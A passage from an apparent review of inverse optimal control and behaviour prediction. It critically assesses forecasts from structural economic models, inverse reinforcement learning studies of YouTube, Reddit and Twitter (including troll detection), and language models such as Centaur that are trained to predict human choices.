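Judging by the descriptions in Todd and Wolpin's review, about eight of the 12 models predicted well. One predicted well in British Columbia but overestimated how many people would move from welfare to work in New Brunswick. Two failed, including the model of food spending, and the review does not describe the result of the remaining model. There was no common standard for success, and this count includes the PROGRESA model as a success despite its errors for boys.

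Choi (2018) is the other failure in which a good fit did not ensure good predictions. The study estimated six versions of a model of work and welfare from data on people under Minnesota's old welfare rules, and some versions fitted the data very well. The new rules let people keep more of their benefits when they worked. The experiment found a substantial fall in working hours, but the models predicted a small fall or a rise. They also predicted that more people in Vermont would claim welfare, but the experiment there found no change.

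One of the successful studies changed people's beliefs instead of their pay. Miller, de Paula and Valente (2020) asked women in Mozambique how likely they thought they were to become pregnant, then told a randomly chosen group the actual risk. Among women who had underestimated it, the share intending to use contraception rose by 4.4 percentage points, compared with a predicted 4.8. The researchers didn't have to infer beliefs from behaviour because they asked about them directly, but the outcome was also self-reported, as an intention to use contraception.

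An accurate forecast may not show which cost function a person actually has. If the analyst knows how much people value money, then a grant or bonus changes costs by a known amount, and such a change can't distinguish Anna's costs from Ben's. The PROGRESA and teacher studies mainly test the estimated value of money and the assumptions about how people choose.

Field studies may be more informative when the change affects what people can do later. Kaboski and Townsend (2011) studied a Thai programme that gave villages money to lend, which made borrowing easier and so changed the future situations a household could reach. They fitted a model to five years of data from before the programme, and the effects it predicted on consumption and investment were statistically indistinguishable from the actual ones.

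### Choosing a model after seeing the results

Researchers often adjust a model until it fits. Todd and Wolpin acknowledge that they chose the exact form of the PROGRESA utility function partly this way. Holding back some data protects against overfitting only if the held-back results do not influence the model.

Suppose a wrong model has a one-in-ten chance of predicting the held-back data well by luck. If a researcher tries eight such models, and their errors are independent, there is a 57% chance that at least one will succeed. Different versions of the same model usually make related errors, so the real chance may be lower, but readers still need to know how many versions failed. Duflo and colleagues reported the versions that failed as well as those that succeeded.

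Researchers may also know the result before they build the model. In 2000, two years before the first version of the PROGRESA model, Todd co-wrote an analysis of the programme's effects on enrolment. The large errors that she and Wolpin later reported suggest that they did not adjust their model to match those effects, but their forecast was still less independent than one made before anyone knew the outcome.

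Publication bias could also inflate the success rate, so the true rate could be well below two-thirds. Researchers whose forecasts fail may revise the model until it works or abandon the study, and journals may prefer successful forecasts. A review of completed papers would then miss many of the failures.

Researchers can reduce these problems by keeping the test data away from the people building the models. Schorfheide and Wolpin (2016) analysed a case in which a policymaker hires two modellers who want their own models to look good. In their numerical example, the policymaker did best by giving the modellers data from only the treatment group or only the control group, and testing their predictions on the other. Researchers can also publish a forecast before the policy starts, when there are no results to fit.

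## Records from television services and social media

Television services and social networks record what millions of people do in ordinary life. But researchers who analyse these records rarely know people's incentives, and usually can't change them as laboratory experimenters or governments can. In most studies they therefore test how well a model predicts or classifies behaviour, even when they draw conclusions about what people want.

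### Ranking the next programme

Wang and colleagues tested their Wasserstein method, which moves baseline trajectories towards lower costs, on four sets of records.

| Records | Users | Events | Events per user | What the model ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television viewing over 11 months | 7,100 | 2,392,010 | 337 | 436 programmes |
| Yelp reviews, 2004–2015 | 100 | 35,093 | 351 | 17,213 businesses |
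| Reddit discussions, January 2014 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 1,403 groups |
| Twitter posts | 280,000 | 550,000 | 2 | 280,000 users |

Each model was trained on between half and four-fifths of the trajectories and tested on the rest. Whenever a user watched, reviewed or discussed something in the test data, the model ranked everything the user could have chosen. For Twitter, it ranked all the users by how likely each was to post at that moment. The score is how often the model ranked the actual choice, or the user who actually posted, first or among the first five.

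The Wasserstein method scored highest on all four sets. On the first three, its success rate was on average 10–20% higher than those of the Kullback-Leibler version of the same method and generative adversarial imitation learning. The latter trains a policy until a second neural network can't distinguish its behaviour from the user's, and it doesn't produce a cost function. The Wasserstein method also outperformed behaviour cloning and two point-process models, one of them a Hawkes process.

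Wang and colleagues write that their method learns each user's "true cost function". The score can't show this, because it depends only on how the model ranks the options. In the example of Anna and Ben, a model of Anna that used Ben's costs would score exactly as well as one that used her own.

The results don't show that a cost function improved prediction, either. The Kullback-Leibler version also has a cost function but did worse, and Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the Wasserstein distance. To find out what the cost function added, they would have to compare their method with one that uses the same distance but learns the policy directly. They outline such a method in the paper but didn't include it in the comparison. The point-process models had fixed formulas, so the neural network may have beaten them only because it was more flexible.

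Wang and colleagues also don't say which baseline behaviour they used in these experiments. The recovered costs depend on that choice, as in the autoplay example.

### Whether friends influenced 90% of Twitter users

Wang and colleagues report that, for 90% of the people in the Twitter data, friends' behaviour influenced when they posted, while the rest were more self-centred. They had used this contrast to argue that people on social networks have different cost functions. But they don't define influence or explain how they measured it.

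The users posted about twice each on average, and some of those posts were in the test data. It is hard to learn from one or two posts whether a user responds to friends. Suppose a user follows 200 friends who each post once every two days, or about four posts an hour in total. If the friends post at random times, about 98% of the user's own posts will come within an hour after a friend's post, even if the user never reads what the friends write.

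Friends also post at the same time for other reasons, such as watching the same football match. To isolate the influence of friends' posts, a researcher would need something that changed only what the user saw from friends. For example, the platform could hide some friends' posts from randomly chosen users.

### Testing whether any utility function fits

In *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior*, Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2019) used records of about 140,000 YouTube videos from 2007 to 2015. They tested whether any utility function could explain the commenting behaviour before estimating one.

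The test comes from the theory of *rational inattention*, which assumes that finding things out takes effort. In this theory, people first choose how closely to look at a situation, then take the best action given what they learned. An analyst sees the situation and the action, but not what the person learned or how much effort it took.

The set-up is coarse. Each "agent" is a group of viewers, such as everyone who responds to music videos, with about 3,500 members on average. The state is one of two, depending on whether a video had more than 10,000 views one day after publication. The six possible actions combine few or many comments (divided at 100) with a negative, neutral or positive balance of likes and dislikes, both measured two days after publication.

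The first condition is that no other action would have been better, given what the group's action suggests it had learned:

Σ p(x | a) [ u(x, a) − u(x, b) ] ≥ 0

Here a is an action the group took, b is any alternative, and the sum runs over the two states x. The term p(x | a) is the probability that a video was in state x, given that the group responded with a. If 80% of the videos that got many positive comments also had many views, then posting many positive comments must have a higher expected utility than the other five responses when the chance of many views is 80%.

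The second condition concerns attention and compares two groups:

G(1, 1) + G(2, 2) ≥ G(1, 2) + G(2, 1)

where G(i, j) is the highest expected utility that group j could get with the information group i gathered. If the groups swapped their levels of attention, the total cost of attention would stay the same. A swap that raised their total utility would therefore show that at least one group had chosen its level badly. This is how the test can work without knowing what attention costs.

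Suppose viewers of news videos judge correctly whether a video is popular 90% of the time, and viewers of gaming videos 60% of the time. If a correct judgement is worth 1 in news and 3 in gaming, the total is 2.7. Swapping the two accuracy rates would raise it to 3.3, so those utilities fail the test. If a correct judgement is worth 3 in news and 1 in gaming, the total is 3.3, and swapping would lower it to 2.7. The analyst doesn't know the utilities, so the groups pass if at least one set of utilities passes.

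Hoiles and colleagues applied the test to every pair of YouTube's 18 video categories. Forty-five of the 153 pairs passed, and these were all the pairs among ten categories, which contain 90% of the videos. This test allowed attention to have any cost. When the researchers assumed that the cost was proportional to Shannon mutual information, the standard measure of how much a signal reveals, only two categories passed. With a more general measure, zero to three passed, depending on one parameter.

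On average, the pairs that failed would have passed if the conditions had been loosened by only 0.12% of the overall size of the utilities, and the researchers conclude that behaviour in all 18 categories was approximately rational. But the pairs that passed also did so narrowly, by an average of 0.7%.

### What passing the test shows

A utility that is the same for every state and action, like a cost of zero everywhere, satisfies both conditions as published. The researchers must have excluded it in their calculation, since eight categories failed, but they don't give the rule they used. They also don't report how often a group with no stable utility would pass, so it is hard to tell how demanding the test was.

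The first condition ruled nothing out. When the researchers dropped the attention condition, all 18 categories passed.

Hoiles and colleagues also conclude from the recovered utilities that people prefer to comment on popular videos. However, a video with more viewers will usually get more comments even if nobody cares about popularity. The curve the researchers fitted to their data gives about 10 comments for 1,000 views and 580 for 100,000, so a view of a popular video was less likely to lead to a comment (0.6% compared with 1%).

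The timing is also a problem. In the model, the group responds to the number of views counted after one day. But the comments and ratings counted after two days include those made on the first day, before that number existed.

Even a demanding test would provide little evidence about individuals. The agent is a crowd of people who may comment for opposite reasons, so a utility function that explains the crowd's behaviour may not describe anyone in it.

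The study predicted whether videos would get few or many comments with 83% accuracy, but a simpler rule would have done better. The researchers estimated utilities from 80% of the videos, using nine categories that fitted the model. For each category and each of the two view levels, they predicted the action with the highest utility and compared it with the action most strongly associated with that view level in the remaining videos. Of the 18 predictions, 15 were right about whether there would be few or many comments, but only five gave exactly the right action. Predicting many comments for videos with many views and few comments for the others would have been right in 16 cases.

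Adding the attention condition reduced the mean squared error of the predictions from 3.85 to 2.45, with the six actions numbered from 1 to 6. This is some evidence that the condition describes a real pattern in how the groups behave, which a less constrained model misses.

### Reddit users compared by policy

Yuan, Schneider and Rizoiu (2025), in *Behavioral Homophily in Social Media via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied whether people who discuss different subjects behave alike. They chose 662 Reddit users from 15 communities, including ones about politics, football and video games, and analysed 5.9 million posts and comments.

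They described each user's activity with 12 states and six actions. Nine of the states record what the user has just done, such as starting a discussion or posting a reply that disagrees with someone. The other three record that the user has received a reply that agrees, disagrees or is neutral. The user can then wait, start a new discussion, comment on the original post, or reply in one of the same three ways.

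For each user, the researchers inferred a reward function and solved the forward problem to get a policy, which is a 12-by-6 table of action probabilities. They measured how different two users were by comparing their tables, giving more weight to the states each user was often in. Users in the football community behaved similarly to users in a community for the game *League of Legends*, although the two groups talked about very different things.

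The researchers also sorted the tables into five types of user:

- 263 mostly comment on original posts but sometimes reply to other people
- 136 divide their activity fairly evenly, with slightly more replies
- 124 often post replies that disagree
- 114 comment almost entirely on original posts
- 25 mostly start discussions

The choice of five was a compromise, because one statistical criterion favoured two types and another favoured ten.

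None of these comparisons uses the rewards directly. An analyst could have made the same kind of table by counting how often each user took each action in each state. No other table would make that user's record more probable, so the reward step can't improve the fit to that record. It might help with new data for states the user was rarely in, where counts are unreliable. A table has 60 independent numbers, while this method derives a user's policy from 12 rewards, one for each state. That restriction could smooth out noise or remove real differences between users.

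Yuan and colleagues found that most users' records were more probable under their own inferred policy than under any of 1,000 random policies. This is an easy test, since the average policy of all 662 users would probably pass it for most of them. Comparing the inferred policies with counted frequencies on a held-out part of each record would show what the reward step adds.

The researchers suggest that some people use Reddit to disagree with others, because they do it often. These people might be trying to correct mistakes or win an audience. The software that labelled replies as agreeing or disagreeing was right about 68% of the time in the researchers' tests on comments from five communities about politics and social issues. It may have been less accurate on conversations about football or *Minecraft*.

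The researchers also left out votes because they couldn't tell when people had cast them, and they expect the omission to cause only a minor bias. But votes determine which comments others see, and each user's profile displays a total score based on them, so many people may be posting to get votes.

### Rewards as clues to Russian trolls

During the 2016 American presidential election, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, employed people to run misleading Twitter accounts. Luceri, Giordano and Ferrara (2020), in *Detecting Troll Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to identify these "trolls" without reading what they wrote. They compared 342 accounts from a list published by the US Congress with 1,981 ordinary accounts.

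Grouping the accounts by their actions alone didn't separate out the trolls, who made up between 5% and 17% of each of the five groups. The researchers then looked at how each account's actions related to feedback from other people. An account could be in one of three states: someone had just retweeted it, someone had replied to it or mentioned it, or nothing had happened. It could tweet, retweet, reply or do nothing.

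For each account, they inferred a reward for each of the 12 combinations of state and action, and gave these to a standard classifier. The classifier's AUC was 89.1%, so it would give a random troll a higher score than a random ordinary user 89.1% of the time. It caught 79.5% of the trolls and cleared 83.2% of the other users. At these rates, it would flag 272 trolls and 333 ordinary users in the full set of accounts.

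The researchers computed the rewards from the record, so the rewards contain no information about an account that the record lacks, though they may still summarise it conveniently. In *Exposing Influence Campaigns in the Age of LLMs*, Ezzeddine, Ayoub and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network directly on the sequences of actions and feedback, without inferring rewards. They got an AUC of about 91% on the same 342 and 1,981 accounts. Inferring rewards was therefore not necessary for finding trolls, though the two studies differ in other ways and the gap between their results is small.

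Luceri and colleagues also used the rewards to explain behaviour. They concluded that ordinary users care more about other people's retweets, while trolls post whatever feedback they get. But their model gives one weight to each kind of feedback and one to each kind of action, and the reward for a combination is the sum of the two:

r(s, a) = (weight of feedback s) + (weight of action a)

Tweeting therefore adds the same reward compared with doing nothing, whether or not someone has just retweeted the account. This is true for both trolls and ordinary users. The model can't describe a person who enjoys tweeting more after a retweet, so its rewards are poor evidence about who responds to feedback in this way.

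The rewards also depend on the dynamics, which the researchers estimated separately for each account by counting transitions in its record. Some records had as few as 20 events, but three states and four actions give 36 transition probabilities to estimate.

Even accurate rewards might not have been the trolls' own. They worked for an organisation, so their behaviour may have reflected their instructions.

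### Supportive and opposing replies

Geissler and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Analyzing the Strategy of Propaganda using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the same approach to study support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They began with 349,455 Twitter messages with pro-Russian hashtags, which 132,131 accounts posted between February and July 2022. They kept only the 1,054 accounts, less than 1% of the total, that posted in English, sent at least five of the messages and received at least five retweets or replies.

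Geissler and Feuerriegel divided replies into supportive and opposing, which gave four states and 16 rewards for each account. An automated tool classified about 71 of the 642 accounts it could assess as bots and the rest as humans. For both groups, the rewards for acting were highest after a retweet. Bots also had higher rewards after supportive replies than after opposing ones, while humans had higher rewards after opposing replies. The researchers take this as a sign that bots reinforce one another while humans are more likely to argue with critics.

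The rewards don't support this interpretation well, because they come from the same kind of sum as in the troll study. If a human's reward for replying is higher after an opposing message than after a supportive one, the reward for doing nothing is higher by the same amount. The result therefore doesn't show that humans found it more rewarding to argue. Counting how often each group replied to its critics would give more direct evidence.

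The "opposing" replies also included neutral ones, because the researchers combined the two categories before training their classifier. When they checked a set of accounts with a second bot-detection tool, the two tools agreed on only 62% of them. The estimated rewards for humans were similar with the second tool, but those for bots changed somewhat.

If the labels were right, the method produced reward functions for about 71 automated accounts as easily as for people. Those rewards can describe what the software did and perhaps what its operators intended, but the software need not have had any aims.

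### What the records leave out

None of these studies had an independent description of the dynamics. Barnes and colleagues (2024) did, because a road map shows where each turn leads. They used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Rawat and Rust believe this is the largest application of inverse optimal control ever published. Nothing comparable to a road map exists for tweets, since what follows a tweet depends on who is online, what else they are reading and how the platform orders their posts.

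The records also show what people chose, but not what was on their screens. Suppose a viewer has no preference between a drama and a comedy, and picks whichever the service lists first 80% of the time. If the drama is first on 90% of evenings, the viewer will watch it on 74% of them. An analyst who doesn't know the order, and assumes that λ is 1, will infer that the drama's cost to this viewer is 1.05 lower than the comedy's. If the service starts listing the comedy first on 90% of evenings, the analyst will still expect the viewer to choose the drama 74% of the time, but the viewer will choose it only 26% of the time.

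A change like that would expose the mistake, but none of these studies tested its predictions under new conditions. Platforms could run such tests by changing what follows an action for randomly chosen users. For example, two people might post equally often, one to get replies and the other because they enjoy writing. If the platform stopped showing them replies for a month, the first would probably post less, while the second would have little reason to change.

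## Prediction contests with generative models

Large language models weaken the usual argument for recovering a cost function, which is that it predicts behaviour under new conditions, while a cloned policy repeats what it learned under the old ones. An analyst can describe new conditions to a language model in words, and its predictions may then change without it being given a cost function. If those predictions are accurate, an analyst who only wants forecasts may not need inverse optimal control.

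### A language model trained on human choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, introduced Centaur, the best-known model of this kind. They turned the records of 160 psychology experiments into text, including the instructions and what each participant saw and chose. The collection, Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. Many of the tasks are "bandits", in which people choose between slot machines with unknown payouts. Others test memory or category learning.

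The researchers started from Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B. They added parameters equal to 0.15% of the original number and trained only these to predict the participants' choices. This is behaviour cloning, with everything in the session before each choice as the state.

The measure of accuracy is *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the choice the person made, averaged over choices. A lower log loss means better predictions. The table compares Centaur with Llama before the extra training and with specialised cognitive models, such as models of how people learn from rewards.

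| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A bandit task with three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

For new participants, Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64% (a loss of 0.44), compared with 57% for the cognitive models. It beat them in all but one experiment. The second test changed the story from spaceships to magic carpets. The training data contained no bandit task with exactly three options and no study of logical reasoning.

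The comparison with cognitive models was not quite fair, because Binz and colleagues gave each cognitive model one set of parameters for all participants, while Centaur could adapt to each person from their earlier choices. Suppose half of the participants choose the riskier gamble 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time. A model that makes the same prediction for everyone has a log loss of 0.69. One that infers each person's group from their earlier choices has a log loss of 0.33, even though it explains risk-taking no better. This difference is about three times Centaur's average lead over the cognitive models.

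The cognitive model in the three-option test was also a weak baseline. Its parameters came from a two-option task, and random guessing among three options would have scored 1.10. The comparison with Llama is more informative because it shows that training on some experiments improved predictions in others. Forecasting behaviour under new conditions with a generative model requires this kind of improvement.

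### What the predictions depend on

A model can predict choices in a new task without using information about the task, because people's choices follow patterns. Someone who has pressed the same button ten times will probably press it again. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns. Centaur still beat the cognitive models in some tasks when it was given no information about the task, and lost to them in others when it wasn't given the earlier choices.

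Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks in which it had matched people best. When they removed the instructions, or replaced them with an instruction to always output the letter J, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four. When they left only the list of choices, it beat those models on two. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions.

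The test with the letter J doesn't support that conclusion well. The rest of the text showed that the participant had often pressed other buttons. Someone predicting the next choice should infer that the participant wasn't following the order to press J, so they shouldn't predict J every time. Centaur also did best with the original instructions, so it did use them. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took part in neither study, said that "the broader programme is not refuted", but that Liu and Ding had shifted the burden of proof. Centaur's developers did not respond to Live Science before publication.

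A larger test separated the instructions from what participants saw during the task. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and examined eight of them on 27 experiments. They measured how much of a model's advantage over random guessing remained as they took information away:

- without the instructions, 84% remained
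- when they also replaced details with vague phrases, such as "some points" for the number of points, the models did worse than guessing (−12%)
- with only the earlier choices and a minimal description of the options, they did worse still (−26%)

By this measure, the details of what people saw and were told account for about 76% of the loss, so earlier choices alone were not enough for these models. But a model that had only lost information could still guess at random, which would score zero. Scores below zero mean that the altered text pushed the models towards wrong predictions, perhaps because it was unlike anything in their training. The 76% may therefore overstate how much they normally rely on the details. Oh and Gobet didn't run this test on Centaur itself.

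In their tests on new participants in familiar experiments, models with about a hundredth of Centaur's parameters could match it. Their results for new experiments are less encouraging. On 18 experiments from outside Psych-101, only three of the 14 trained models beat the best general language model in the study, which had no special training on human choices. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur predicted new tasks better than the Llama model it came from. These findings are compatible, since training can improve a model without making it better than a larger or newer one.

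### Predicting one choice and producing a whole session

In most of these tests, the model predicts one choice and is then given the person's actual choice before predicting the next. To simulate behaviour, an analyst has to feed the model's own choices back into it, so errors can compound, as they can for any policy learned by behavioural cloning.

If a viewer always stops after three episodes, a cloned policy that mistakenly goes on to a fourth was trained on no examples of what this viewer does next. Suppose the clone makes a mistake on 1% of steps in familiar states and a session has 100 steps. On average, it will be wrong on one step if it recovers at once from each mistake, but on about 37 if every step after the first mistake is also wrong. While mistakes are rare, doubling the session length doubles the number of wrong steps in the first case and roughly quadruples it in the second.

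Researchers can reduce this drift in several ways. In *dataset aggregation*, they run the clone, ask the person what he or she would do in the states it reached, and add the answers to the training data. An instructor can answer such questions about driving, but a streaming service can't go back and observe what a viewer would have done after a fourth episode. Generative adversarial imitation learning, described earlier, compares whole simulated trajectories with real ones, so it can penalise drift during training, but it needs a way to simulate what follows each action. An analyst who knows the dynamics and has recovered the right cost function can also derive a policy for states that the person never visited.

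Very accurate prediction limits drift too. Let D be the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the model's trajectories from the person's. If the simulation uses the real dynamics, D is the sum over all steps of the model's excess log loss, meaning its loss above that of a perfect predictor. No event can then differ in probability between the real and simulated sessions by more than

√(D/2)

If a model's excess loss is 0.0001 per step, a session of 100 steps has D = 0.01, and the model's probability for any pattern in the session is within about 7 percentage points of the true probability. With an excess of 0.01 per step, the limit is about 71 points, which guarantees very little. Participants in Psych-101 made an average of 178 choices each. Nobody knows the loss of a perfect predictor, so Centaur's lead over the cognitive models doesn't show which of these cases Centaur resembles.

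Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested whether Centaur behaves like a person when it continues from its own earlier choices. In one task, one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, and the two swap payout rates after 50 trials. People usually notice and switch. If someone switches once in 100 trials, a rule that repeats their last choice would correctly predict 98 of the 99 choices after the first. If the rule had to continue from its own choices, it would keep choosing the same machine after the swap.

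Centaur predicted choices in this task better than Llama did, but adapted less to the swap when it generated its own choices. In some runs it kept choosing the first machine to the end. The choices it predicted came from a simulated learner, so this part of the study doesn't compare Centaur with people directly. In a card-sorting task outside Centaur's training data, a specialised model did better than Centaur at both prediction and simulation.

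The results for a third task, the "horizon task", conflict with the original paper. People explore more in this task when they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, running alone, explored about as much as people and earned a similar score (54.1, compared with 52.8 for people). Their test counted scores within three points of each other as equivalent, a margin larger than the standard deviation among participants. Namazova and colleagues looked at how often Centaur chose the better machine as the session went on, and found neither the effect of the number of choices left nor the improvement that people show. Similar average scores can come from different patterns of choices over time, but that doesn't explain why one group found human-like exploration and the other did not.

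### Language models as simulated participants

Some researchers use general chatbots in place of participants. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, examined this practice with Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101 with about 26 million responses from 208,021 people. Companies first train a language model to continue text, then train it further to be a helpful assistant. This second stage, called post-training, made models worse at predicting people's responses in all three model families tested, and the gap was larger in newer models. One likely reason is that companies reward correct reasoning, while people make characteristic mistakes.

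A simulated participant has to fail at the same things people do. Science (2025) reported critics' objections that Centaur could recall far more digits than people can and gave superhuman reaction times. A list of digits stays in the model's input, so the model can repeat it without anything like human short-term memory. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the model lacks the most basic limits of human cognition and so behaves implausibly under simple changes to an experiment. Most cost functions in this field also have no memory limits unless the analyst adds them.

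Describing a particular person to a model hardly helps it predict that person. Binz and colleagues added details such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire results, and predictions changed by at most 0.02 standard deviations. Information about what the person did in other tasks seems more useful. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) recorded 591 people, each in several of 12 tasks, and trained a model to predict someone's choices in one task from their choices in another. When it predicted decisions about risk or delay from behaviour in a different type of task, its log loss was 0.72, compared with 0.80 for Centaur. The improvement depended on the earlier behaviour coming from the same person. A general language model with the same information reached 0.735, so the special training helped only a little here.

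Something about a person therefore carries over from one task to another, perhaps a preference such as a dislike of risk or a habit such as answering quickly.

Forecasting the effect of an intervention is harder than producing realistic answers. Suppose a message raises average support for a policy from 60 to 62 out of 100. A simulation that gives 61 with and without the message is only one point off each time, but it predicts no effect. Another that gives 50 without the message and 52 with it predicts the two-point effect correctly, even though both averages are ten points too low.

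In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used three small, older language models to simulate a climate experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. On a 100-point scale, the simulated answers were about 25 points from each person's real ones, close to the 23 points for simple regressions fitted to people's answers. But the models missed the average effects of the interventions by about 9 points, twice as much as the regressions did. Across countries, the realism of the simulated answers was only weakly correlated with the accuracy of the estimated effects (0.10).

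Choosing the most realistic simulation could make forecasts worse. When the researchers showed the models answers from similar people, the simulated answers became more accurate, but errors in the estimated effects grew in eight of nine comparisons. The models also exaggerated the link between attitudes and actions. Belief in climate change correlated with environmental action at only 0.11 among real participants, compared with 0.39 in one model's standard simulation. Newer models may do better, but we couldn't tell from realistic answers alone.

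### Learning costs from Google Maps routes

Inverse optimal control suits route planning because a map supplies the dynamics and the same road can be part of many journeys. In a city with 10,000 junctions, a table of cloned policies would need 100 million entries, one for each pair of junction and destination. Inverse optimal control needs only tens of thousands of numbers, one cost for each stretch of road, and these can be used to predict journeys nobody has recorded. A neural network could also generalise between destinations, but it would have to learn from examples what a route planner computes from the map.

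In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), Barnes and colleagues learned rewards for a road network with hundreds of millions of states. At that size, the main difficulty is solving the forward problem repeatedly. A deterministic planner that finds the single best route needs little computation, but copes badly with drivers who deviate from that route. A stochastic policy is more robust because it allows for many routes, but it needs much more computation. Their method combines the two, and an adjustable planning horizon sets the balance between them. They also compressed the map and divided it into regions that computers could process in parallel.

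The 16–24% improvement in route quality mentioned earlier shows that inverse optimal control can work at this scale, but it doesn't measure how much better learned rewards are than imitation. To measure that, researchers would have to give a cloned policy the same trips and map, then compare its routes with those from the learned rewards, both on ordinary journeys and after road closures. Better routes also don't show that the learned rewards are the drivers' own, since drivers may avoid a road only because they wrongly believe it is slow.

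### A ceiling for simpler theories

Analysts can use a generative model to judge a cost function as well as to compete with it. If a cost function predicts 60% of choices correctly, the other 40% may be random, or the cost function may be missing something. A flexible model trained on the same data estimates how many of the choices anyone could predict.

Fudenberg and colleagues, in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), turned this idea into a measure:

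completeness = (error of a naive rule − error of the theory) / (error of the naive rule − error of the best possible rule)

A theory's completeness is 0% if it does no better than the naive rule and 100% if it captures all the predictable variation. In the magic-carpet task, each choice was between two options, so the naive rule is random guessing, which has a log loss of 0.69. If Centaur's 0.51 is the best possible, the cognitive model's 0.61 gives it a completeness of about 45%. This is probably too low, because completeness should be calculated with a theory's best-fitting parameters, and the cognitive model's parameters came from another experiment.

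Fudenberg and colleagues measured the completeness of models of how people value lotteries, play an unfamiliar game for the first time and make up random sequences, and found that it varied considerably. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reports that several studies have found economic models nearly complete for their data. In those cases, a flexible predictor can improve little on the economic model's predictions under the same conditions.

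Completeness doesn't measure whether a cost function is the right one. Ben's costs predict Anna's evenings at home as well as her own do, so both are equally complete. The logarithm of a cloned policy, used as a cost function, is also as complete as the clone. Economists therefore also report *restrictiveness*, as in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020). They measure it by generating artificial data and checking how closely the theory can fit them. A theory that fits almost any data is unrestrictive, so a good fit to real data is weak evidence for it. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) combines the two concerns in one score, which falls if a theory also allows many predictions that fit badly.

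Flexible predictors can also help researchers find better theories. Oh and Gobet recount that Peterson and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on about 13,000 choice problems involving risk, and that it captured regularities all 21 existing theories had missed. The network recovered the familiar S-shaped curve of prospect theory, in which each further unit gained or lost matters less than the one before. It also showed that the value people give an outcome depends on the other outcomes on offer, in ways no existing theory had described.

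Binz and colleagues used Centaur in a similar way on an experiment with fewer than 100 participants, too few to train a flexible model from scratch. People chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert only to break ties. The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but this rule did not. In these cases, people chose the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it.

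The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations. This reduced the score on a standard measure of misfit from 181.7 to 71.7, slightly better than the 72.5 of Centaur, whose performance was supposed to be a ceiling. They appear to have tested the new formula on the same responses they used to devise it, so it still needs a test on new participants.

A generative model can also help with inverse optimal control by estimating the choice probabilities that Hotz and Miller's shortcut requires, including those for states that rarely appear in the record. Any errors in these estimates carry over to the inferred costs.

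### When accurate prediction is enough

A generative model usually predicts behaviour better than inverse optimal control when there is a large record of behaviour in similar conditions. A streaming service can predict how many people will be watching tomorrow evening without knowing why they watch. A generative model also suits behaviour that nobody can describe well as noisy optimisation, because a wrong behavioural model distorts the cost function that inverse optimal control infers. A generative model is most likely to predict behaviour in new conditions when its training data include many similar changes. Psych-101 contains tasks with many different payoffs, so a model trained on it can learn how people respond to payoffs.

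Oh and Gobet accept that even very accurate models of this kind do not explain how people make a choice. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues more strongly that Centaur leads away from a theory of the mind, towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. Inferring aims from such models meets the same difficulty as inferring cost functions. A language model given only Anna's and Ben's evenings at home has no basis for giving them different forecasts, even if the analyst adds that they are going on holiday and can sleep in. If half the people with such records are like Anna and half like Ben, a well-trained model will predict that each watches on 52% of holiday evenings, which is correct on average but too low for Anna (73%) and too high for Ben (31%).

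## People's own judgements compared with their behaviour

An analyst who can't tell from the record whether Anna minds being tired could ask her. But her answer may not settle the question, because a person's "true cost function" can mean either the costs that best explain what the person does, including under new conditions, or the costs the person would endorse after thinking calmly about their choices.

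When a viewer stays up until one every night and regrets it every morning, the costs that explain the behaviour differ from the costs the viewer endorses. The explanatory costs put a high penalty on stopping at midnight, while the endorsed costs might give tiredness enough weight to make eleven o'clock the best time to stop. A company needs the explanatory costs to plan its server capacity and the endorsed costs to help the viewer.

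IOC can claim to estimate only the explanatory costs, subject to the ambiguities described earlier. An analyst who assumes near-optimal choice treats the two kinds of cost as the same. A model that includes a bias such as hyperbolic discounting can separate them, but the analyst has to decide what counts as a bias, because behaviour may show that someone gives the future little weight but not that they would rather give it more.

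### Sharing control of when to stop

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a person who scrolls through a series of items, such as short videos. An impulsive part and a reflective part share control. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive part, and the person goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective part decides.

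After each item, the reflective part stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, it does not regain it that session. Each item is worth v on average to the reflective part while it is interested, and nothing afterwards. The time spent on an item could have gone to something worth W, such as sleep.

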